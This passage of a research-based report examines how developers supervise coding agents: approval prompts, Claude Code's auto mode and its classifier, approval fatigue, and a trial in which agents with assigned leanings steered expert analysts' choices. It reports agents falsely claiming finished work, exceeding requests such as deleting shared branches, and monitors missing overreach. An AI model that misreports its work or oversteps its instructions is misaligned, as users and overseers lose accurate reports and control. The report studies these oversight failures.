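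Newer figures suggest that both readings are partly right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to take a particular action but rejected 39 percent of its plans, so they evidently think about the direction of the work. The 97 percent is harder to interpret because most commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. But most of the 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic trial also approved a planted dangerous command. By the summer of 2026, 25 percent of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About 62 percent of users had at some point used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

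On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so users now have to change a setting if they want to approve actions. Previously, they had to change a setting to stop approving them. The February figures may therefore have understated how much freedom people were happy to give, because some beginners hadn't found the setting. Any count of sessions without user approvals since August would overstate it, because it would include people who never thought about whether to approve actions.

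### What 203 developers said about their own supervision

Logs rarely show whether people who read an agent's code carefully are as careful about its commands. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both in a survey. They recruited current users of coding agents through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to reach developers outside North America. Participants could receive $6.

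That payment attracted many low-quality responses. Of 583 submissions, Wu and colleagues discarded 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had a similar defect, including five in which the respondent identified as a bot or language model. The remaining responses from social media fell into two groups, one completed much faster than the other, so the team set a cut-off at 13 minutes and removed another 251. They then inspected 38 suspicious cases by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

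The 203 remaining respondents are not a random sample of developers. Nearly two-thirds lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79 percent used Claude Code. The time limit may have excluded some honest respondents who answered quickly, but it removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results had the same direction in both groups.

Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Fifty-three percent chose 4 or 5 for testing and 51 percent for documentation, compared with 39 percent for security and compliance and 34 percent for planning. This order fits the idea that people keep the most important decisions for themselves, but every activity received ratings across the whole scale. About 12 percent supervised agents closely in testing, and 13 percent let them plan independently.

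Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to divide up this variation. The type of activity explained 2.1 percent of it. It would have explained all of it if developers had agreed on a rating for each activity, such as 5 for testing and 2 for planning. Consistent differences between developers, with some giving more autonomy across activities, explained 27.6 percent, though some of that may come from people who tick high numbers on any scale. The remaining 70 percent is unexplained and includes both measurement error and each developer's own exceptions for particular activities.

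Time and tiredness probably also affect how much freedom people give agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with a follow-up survey, software practitioners adjusted how closely they watched an agent based on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. If a company relies on its developers' habits for oversight, the amount of oversight will therefore vary between developers, and perhaps from day to day for the same developer.

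In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than the developer had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rare, or developers may not be looking for them.

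The answers about approval make the second explanation more plausible. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, such as installing software or reading passwords and other secrets. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67 percent of everyone else. With about 100 people in each group, the survey could easily miss a moderate difference, so it doesn't prove that the two habits are unrelated. These figures also include anyone who often approved just one of the seven types without close review. For any single type, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services, and approving a familiar, harmless action without a close look can be sensible. But careful code review clearly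 doesn't guarantee careful approval, and a command that deletes a database or leaks a password may leave no trace in the code the developer later reviews.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve the remaining requests without close review. They compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with approval of each of the seven types of action, and the two rose together in 48 of the 77 pairs, though the links were weak to moderate. Developers who gave more autonomy were no more likely to use other safeguards. Answers to the questions about autonomy and approval may partly reflect the same relaxed attitude. But autonomy in documentation and research had no connection with approval without close review, while autonomy in planning, architecture and security work was linked to it for all seven types of action.

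Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' requests more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much people used agents. These developers may have switched from reading requests to watching the output, as Anthropic's selective-reading explanation suggests. A one-time survey can't test that, and all of these figures rely on people reporting their own habits accurately.

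Supervision is also tiring. More than half of respondents rated each of three activities as very or extremely demanding: understanding code they hadn't written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and coping with uncertainty about whether the output was correct. Agents' own reports were not much help, since 41 percent of respondents often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produced. Although developers still had the final say, half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

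### The work of supervising, step by step

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on projects of their own. Each worked for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers started from an older account by Sheridan, one of the two engineers behind the ten-level scale of automation, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. They ended up with seven stages, which the shop's sales-tax repair can illustrate:

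- Plan: the programmer writes down the goal, the limits and what will count as finished, often revising it several times with the agent's help. Sheridan treated planning and instructing the machine as separate steps, but an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language.
- Monitor: while the agent works, the programmer reads its reasoning and commands, and may send a comment without stopping it. If the plan itself turns out to be wrong, they stop the agent and plan again.
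- Wait: the programmer leaves the agent to it. Some participants started another agent on another task, and one said he or she might do "other work, or I just watch YouTube". People can switch between waiting and monitoring during a single run.
- Review: once the agent has finished, the programmer reads the changes, runs the tests and perhaps puts three items in a basket to see what tax the shop charges.
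- Teach: if the result is wrong, the programmer explains what to change. The agent starts work again, and another review follows.
- Manual Fix: for a small correction, the programmer may find it quicker to edit the code, and then reviews the result.
- Update Assets: the programmer may add the rounding rule to the file of project instructions, so that it becomes part of the next plan.

Participants insisted that Wait was different from Monitor. The distinction matters for Anthropic's figures because a 45-minute turn could mean that the user watched closely the whole time or went to lunch. Sheridan's older account may have influenced the participants' diagrams, since the researchers explained it before anyone started drawing, though they told participants not to feel bound by it.

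Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 long Reddit discussions among developers. In the first 30, they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 204 about planning, but only 73 about monitoring. People may find monitoring dull to write about, so these counts don't measure how developers spend their time. But many contributors said they put more effort into the plan so that they could watch less. One reported that, with good planning, agents could run "for days without interruption".

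Shifting effort to planning needn't reduce a programmer's influence, because they can settle the rounding rule in the plan. But they can't plan for choices they haven't thought of. One of the 19 developers said that a plan never captures everything they want, and that the agent guesses the rest. People discover those guesses only if they notice them during review.

### Who decides what, and who decides how

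In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions Anthropic analyzed for a June 2026 study, people made on average about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. The study used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each session, classify each as planning or execution, and credit it to the user or the agent.

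The summary simplifies the results, because the agent made about 30 percent of the planning decisions, and planning includes the choice of general approach, which most people would call part of the "how". The agent took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept most of the execution decisions. The count excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

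However, a long chain of actions doesn't always mean that the user is less involved. Anthropic also rated how well users seemed to understand their task, and found that an expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Experts give more precise directions and tell the agent what to verify, so they can hand over more work per prompt without giving up the decisions they care about.

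A larger problem is that the share of decisions a person makes doesn't measure how much each decision matters. In the shop, a programmer could make most of the planning decisions and still miss the rounding rule, the only choice that affects customers.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that such choices regularly go wrong. They searched 20,574 real sessions, some from the same collection as Baumann and colleagues' data, and confirmed 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 27 percent of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In almost half of those misreadings, the request had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, one agent took a request for pagination to mean a page that scrolls forever, when the developer wanted separate pages to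 click through.

Developers sometimes tell the agent how to do the work. The most common complaint, in 38 percent of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and many of these instructions were about method. One developer asked for a minimal database change that would let a single column hold empty values, but the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to label the episodes, and its labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72 percent of the time, so the breakdown is approximate. The method also misses cases where the developer raised no objection, either because they never noticed the agent's choice or because they fixed it without comment. The episodes therefore don't show how many choices of method shaped a product without anyone realising.

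A developer can separate what an agent should do from how it does it when any competent method gives the same result, as in correcting a misspelled variable name. The distinction fails when the choice of method changes what people get, and a developer often can't tell in advance which kind of task it is. The distinction may be even weaker in data analysis, where choosing which records to exclude is part of the method but can reverse the answer.

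### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic's employees get new models early and use them heavily, so their habits may show where other developers are heading. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The evidence is limited because these are technical staff describing their employer's product, their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

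Anthropic (2025) found that its staff used Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it. They handed over tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept high-level design and anything that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many expected that boundary to move, and it appears to have been moving already. In the company's logs, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 percent of staff use of Claude Code between February and August 2025, and the average longest chain of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21.

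By the following summer, staff were leaving much more of the execution to Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that engineers still supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote in August that two members of the Claude Code team had told him almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode, in which people don't have to approve each action but can still inspect the result. Anthropic expects that inspection to become a bottleneck as agents produce code faster than people can read it, and an automated reviewer now also reads proposed changes.

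Staff also correct the agent less. In the last five months of 2025, average interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. Anthropic says that corrections and takeovers have continued to fall, even on open-ended problems. Much of the decline probably comes from the agent making fewer mistakes, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they checked its work less. In the company's 2026 figures, a session counts as a success when another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections, so less checking by staff could make the agent look more successful.

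Anthropic also tested how well models judge what to do next. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the test can't show that the model has better judgement overall. It does suggest that engineers who decide only what to do, and leave the how to the agent, will find the agent increasingly able to advise on that decision too.

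## Does asking for approval stop harmful actions?

The approval prompt is the most common form of human oversight. In principle it offers strong protection, because the agent can't act until the user agrees, but it works only if the user reads it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code users were accepting 93 percent of prompts in March. That rate alone doesn't show whether they refuse the few dangerous commands.

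### Why attention fades

Web browsers and phones were asking people for permission long before coding agents existed, and researchers found that the requests often failed. *Let the Agent Do It?* reviews earlier research which found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. People who see security warnings repeatedly can also stop noticing them, which is called habituation. This is especially likely with coding agents. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and the right answer was nearly always yes.

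The habit of approving requests without reading them is hard to break because dangerous requests are rare. Careful reading takes effort every time and hardly ever changes the answer. If one request in a thousand would do damage, a programmer who approves everything unread is right 99.9 percent of the time, and may work for weeks without any sign that they have stopped checking.

The prompts also interrupt other work. People use agents partly so that they can do something else in the meantime. Older automation research summarised by Wu and colleagues found that people monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with other tasks. To judge a command properly, the programmer has to stop, remember what the agent was doing and work out why it needs this step. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

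Even someone who reads an approval prompt may not understand it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user is agreeing to whatever the script contains. Asking less often would help with repetition and interruption, but it wouldn't make the commands easier to understand.

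Some evidence from real work suggests that reviewers' attention fades, although it concerns finished code rather than single commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source projects during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

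However, the reviewers may have been right to trust the agents' code more, since agents improved during 2025 and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. Even at the end, the reviewers approved well under half of the changes they saw. People evidently find more to question in a finished change than in a request to run a command.

### One dangerous command among many

The most direct test of approval prompts is a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only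 the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
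| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the automated check before a command runs would have stopped 943 commands in this trial, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but every user would still have had to answer every prompt.

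The testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that the automated check missed. They refused about 15 percent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 percent of the 116 it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the missed commands instead of 6. Perhaps some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole problem, because about five testers in six approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous early in the session, before they had much chance to get tired.

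### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published the trial a week before changing the default, as part of its case for the change. The company decided what to test and how to describe it, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, and they may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't let them do real damage. A programmer whose own database is at risk would probably refuse more often. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

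The trial also measured only whether dangerous commands got through, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. So auto mode did not get its results by blocking indiscriminately, at least on that kind of work.

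Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6 percent for manual approval and 2.4 percent for auto mode,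 although the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic's sessions may not have followed this pattern, but the figures for flagged sessions alone aren't enough to rule it out.

No independent team appears to have repeated the 1,053-tester trial. The day after it came out, Willison accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims that auto mode protects users from attacks.

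### Would people do better with fewer prompts?

Human approval had more encouraging results in the closest independent comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

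That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial, and the prompts may explain much of the difference. Yan described only 18 actions, each in plain language. Overreach was also common enough that people had reason to look for it. But it wasn't always harmful, so approving it wasn't always a mistake. For instance, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call.

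A second group in the study had an automated reviewer, which let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group saw fewer prompts, most of them for actions that should have been refused, yet it approved 46 percent of the overreach, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve every action. With only 44 and 34 people in the two groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten made people more careful.

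Yan also had a third group write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. The group stopped only about 40 percent of all overreach, although its members felt no less in control than the others. Yan added extra participants to this group after random assignment had finished, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized, but people who chose to be asked evidently didn't always examine the requests.

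Neither study tested people who see only one prompt in a day's work. Someone in that position wouldn't have developed a habit of approving prompts, and getting one would itself suggest that something unusual was happening. They might do far better than Anthropic's testers did even early in their sessions. But they might also have lost track of what the agent was doing, or might assume that an automated check had already dealt with anything dangerous. The figures of 17 and 5 percent come from people who faced a stream of mostly routine prompts, so they don't show what people would do if an agent asked only occasionally.

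### What auto mode passes, blocks and refers

The automated check in auto mode is a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, and it doesn't review every action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for these settings, describes the order in which Claude Code decides:

- The user's own rules usually come first. A programmer can forbid particular actions outright or require a prompt for them, and auto mode respects both kinds of rule.
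- Reading files and editing files inside the project then go ahead without review, apart from some exceptions such as changes to the agent's own settings.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could sway its decision. By default, it allows the agent to install software that the project already lists. It blocks actions such as updating a live product, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending sensitive data elsewhere.

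When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can retry the blocked action with manual approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the earlier online shop example, the agent changes the tax calculation by editing a file inside the project, so neither the programmer nor the classifier would review the change before it was made. The classifier would probably intervene if the agent then tried to deploy the change without being told to, but it is meant to prevent damage and unauthorised actions, not to catch a questionable rounding rule. Manual mode would have shown the programmer the edit, but if they had approved it without reading it, the result would have been the same.

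Auto mode also has to determine what the user has agreed to, which is harder than detecting danger. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project's history). The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In a March test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval.

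*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an early version of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits or risks were not. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that it should have stopped. This was partly because more than a third of all the actions were file edits, which the classifier never saw, but the classifier also missed 70 percent of the actions that it reviewed and should have stopped. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Anthropic has since changed the system, so the exact rate is probably out of date.

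Together with the August trial, these results suggest that auto mode is good at stopping commands that almost anyone would call dangerous, but much less reliable when the right decision depends on what the particular user wanted. Attentive users can judge those cases better because they know what they meant. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. By August, the company was comparing it with a typical user instead of a careful one. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

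Auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although the agent still asks if the user's instructions call for it. This less noticeable feature may take more decisions away from users than the loss of permission prompts does. A clarifying question can raise a judgement call, such as whether to round tax per item or per basket, while permission prompts rarely do because they are about whether to run a command the agent has already chosen. If the agent guesses instead of asking a clarifying question, the user loses a decision they were well placed to make, and no safety check would detect this.

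Anthropic released auto mode in March as an optional preview, but most users will now get it without choosing it. Since August, the company has extended the default beyond individual and team plans. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in a popular code editor, unless a setting changes this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

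By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic found that nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode adds a check for those users because it ignores such broad rules. The minority who were reading every prompt have the most to lose from switching to auto mode.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

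The same users who approved 97 percent of the agent's commands rejected 39 percent of its plans. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, and it concerns goals that the user understands better than anyone. Users also review a plan only once per job, while they review commands dozens of times. Plans therefore avoid most of the conditions that reduce users' attention to commands.

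Still, the two rates measure different things. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who doesn't accept a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change. Many of the 39 percent may therefore be requests for ordinary revisions, not refusals of something harmful. Many of these users had also asked for a plan, so they presumably intended to read it. A plan can be wrong in many more ways than a routine command, which would raise the rejection rate even if people read both with equal care.

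The rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch the dangerous ones. Nobody in Anthropic's trial saw a plan with a harmful step. Later prompts may also omit details that were missing from the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach, because a user who rejects a single command may be objecting to the direction of the work.

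When auto mode is available, Claude Code lets a user approve a plan and start the work in auto mode. If the shop's programmer does this with a plan that reads "correct the tax calculation and rerun the test", the agent can then choose either rounding rule without asking again.

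## When an expert works with an agent, whose judgement settles the question?

Suppose instead that the shop's agent asks about the rounding rule, recommends rounding once on the whole basket, gives honest reasons and waits for an answer. The programmer reads the reasons and agrees. The programmer might have agreed just as readily if the agent had recommended rounding per item, even though the exchange looks like oversight working as it should.

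In a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a coin flip decided which option each expert's agent would favour, and the experts mostly chose that option. The trial tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The experts used Claude Code, but for data analysis, where judgement calls are common and a passing test settles very little.

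### Five decisions without a right answer

The 50 participants all practised causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. They analysed data on a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members an advisory programme. Each participant estimated the programme's effect, then recommended whether to extend it to everyone or end it. The work took about an hour, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on the trial by the German AI news site KIberblick.

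On the way to the recommendation, participants had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options for all five:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Difference-in-differences |
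| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the advised farms with the change in the other farms. The alternative compares the farms' results directly, after adjusting for differences between the two groups. Both methods are standard, and each relies on an assumption that researchers can't fully test with the data.

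Whether the advice counts as a success can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose it raises a farm's yield from 100 to 110 sacks per hectare and its costs from $50 to $60 per hectare. Yield per hectare goes up by 10 percent, but yield per dollar falls from 2 sacks to about 1.8. A cooperative short of land might call this a success, and one short of cash might not, so choosing the measure is a judgement call.

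A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants did not know that their agent had been assigned an option to favour, and KIberblick reports that none guessed.

### How 86 percent agreement becomes a 72-point effect

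On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time. If the agents had no influence, agreement would have averaged 50 percent, even if one option was much more popular. For example, if 80 percent of analysts wanted yield per hectare whatever the agent said, 80 percent would agree with an agent that favoured it and 20 percent would agree with an agent that favoured yield per cost. Because the coin made each agent equally likely to favour either option, these would average to 50 percent.

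Herdagdelen and colleagues compared how often people chose the same option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. About 86 percent of participants chose the option in the first case and about 14 percent in the second, so reversing the agent's lean changed the share by 72 percentage points. With 50 people making four decisions each, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference (p < 0.001).

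If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the 72 points mean that 72 percent of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed on its other side. In the remaining 28 percent, the participant would have made the same choice regardless, and about half of those choices matched the coin by chance, which accounts for the other 14 points of agreement.

So 86 percent slightly exaggerates how often the agent settled the matter, but 72 percent is still a large majority. Although the analysts had the right to make every one of these decisions, a preference randomly assigned to the agent determined most of the outcomes.

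### The recommendation at the end

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if their agent favoured it, which means they agreed with the agent about 58 or 59 percent of the time. This result misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069), since a gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100 even if the agent's preference had no effect.

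The agent had already shaped the evidence by the time the analysts reached the recommendation, so it influenced the important decision as well as the technicalities. An analyst who has settled on yield per dollar as the measure, and sees it fall, will sensibly recommend ending the programme without any encouragement from the agent.

Herdagdelen and colleagues checked this by trying to predict each recommendation from the four earlier leans alone, which had been set by coin flips. They were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This test was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered it in advance. The 82 percent is also only a rough figure, because four leans can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three participants for each combination. The mechanism is still easy to believe because the recommendation was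 supposed to follow from the analysis.

The researchers had also registered a test of whether the agent could get people to recommend something their own estimate did not support, such as extending a programme that appeared to do harm. The lean seemed to raise the chance of this by 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110. We can't learn much about an effect of that size from a trial in which 50 people each make the decision only once.

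These results suggest that keeping the final decision may not be enough to keep a person in charge. A manager who reads the finished analysis and decides about the programme has even less opportunity than the analyst to notice that using yield per hectare would have led to a different conclusion.

### Who spoke first

In 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick. Herdagdelen and colleagues think many participants had no view at that stage. Much of the 72-point effect may therefore come from people who had no strong preference and accepted a reasonable suggestion. That would be less alarming than experts giving up their considered opinions because an agent disagreed.

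But some participants gave up a position they had already taken. When the agent disagreed with a view that a participant had stated, the participant switched 60 percent of the time. The agent's lean raised the rate of switching by 53 points, which implies that only about 7 percent switched when the agent agreed with them. Since participants rarely stated a view first, these percentages probably rest on a few dozen decisions, and the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by people changing their minds as they learned more about the data, because they would have done that whichever way the agent was randomly assigned to lean.

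Participants also seldom looked for the other side of the argument. In 39 percent of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. According to the researchers, the agent's influence lay in "making the case for only one option", which did not require misleading anyone. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Reading the agent's text more closely would not have supplied that explanation, just as it would not have helped with the framing of the shop's failing test.

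Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. The result looks less bad if they were persuaded, because someone who weighs an argument and finds it convincing has used their judgement. These analysts might have rejected a poor argument for a poor option, but the trial can't show whether they would, because it offered them no poor options. If they would have, they were screening out bad methods but not choosing among the good ones.

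### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants accurately remembered most of their decisions, so they had not just lost track of the work. Fifty-two percent of these analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had always decided the way the agent leaned were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

When participants explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

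The second figure is easy to overinterpret, because participants may have left the agent out of their explanations while still remembering its part. An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare would naturally give a reason for that choice, and "The agent suggested it" would sound like an excuse. Many participants evidently did remember the agent's part, since 48 percent did not rate the recommendation as more their own. The repeated arguments are ambiguous too, because the reasons for choosing difference-in-differences are limited and an analyst who had never spoken to an agent might offer the same ones. The nearly verbatim answers are harder to explain this way.

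A reader could not have used the explanations to find out how the decisions came about. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A rule requiring analysts to disclose AI assistance would have the same weakness if they disclosed only what they noticed.

People misjudged what influenced them long before AI agents existed. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the professionals largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own judgement.

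KIberblick describes the agent's early suggestion as an anchor, in the psychological sense. The comparison fits the timing of the suggestion, but unlike a listing price, the agent also gives reasons, in professional language, which the expert can use later to defend the choice. An expert who already has a good reason for a preference has little cause to wonder where the preference came from.

### Why a study of overreliance would have found nothing

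Most research on how people use AI advice measures overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In a typical experiment, researchers give people a set of questions and have the AI get some of them wrong. They then count how often people accept the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones, which requires knowing the correct answer to each question.

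The cooperative's case had no single correct answer. An analyst who agreed with an agent that favoured yield per hectare had made a defensible choice, and so had an analyst who agreed with one that favoured yield per cost. A study of overreliance would have found no errors in either analysis and recorded no overreliance, although the agent's preference had settled most of the decisions. With the coin flip, researchers can compare what people chose under opposite advice without scoring anyone's answer.

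Ordinary review misses the same problem. A colleague who checks the analysis for mistakes will find none in the choice of measure, and the signature will look like evidence that a qualified person reached an independent judgement. The researchers warn that organisations can no longer rely on such signatures as they once did.

### Advisers that want the user to choose badly

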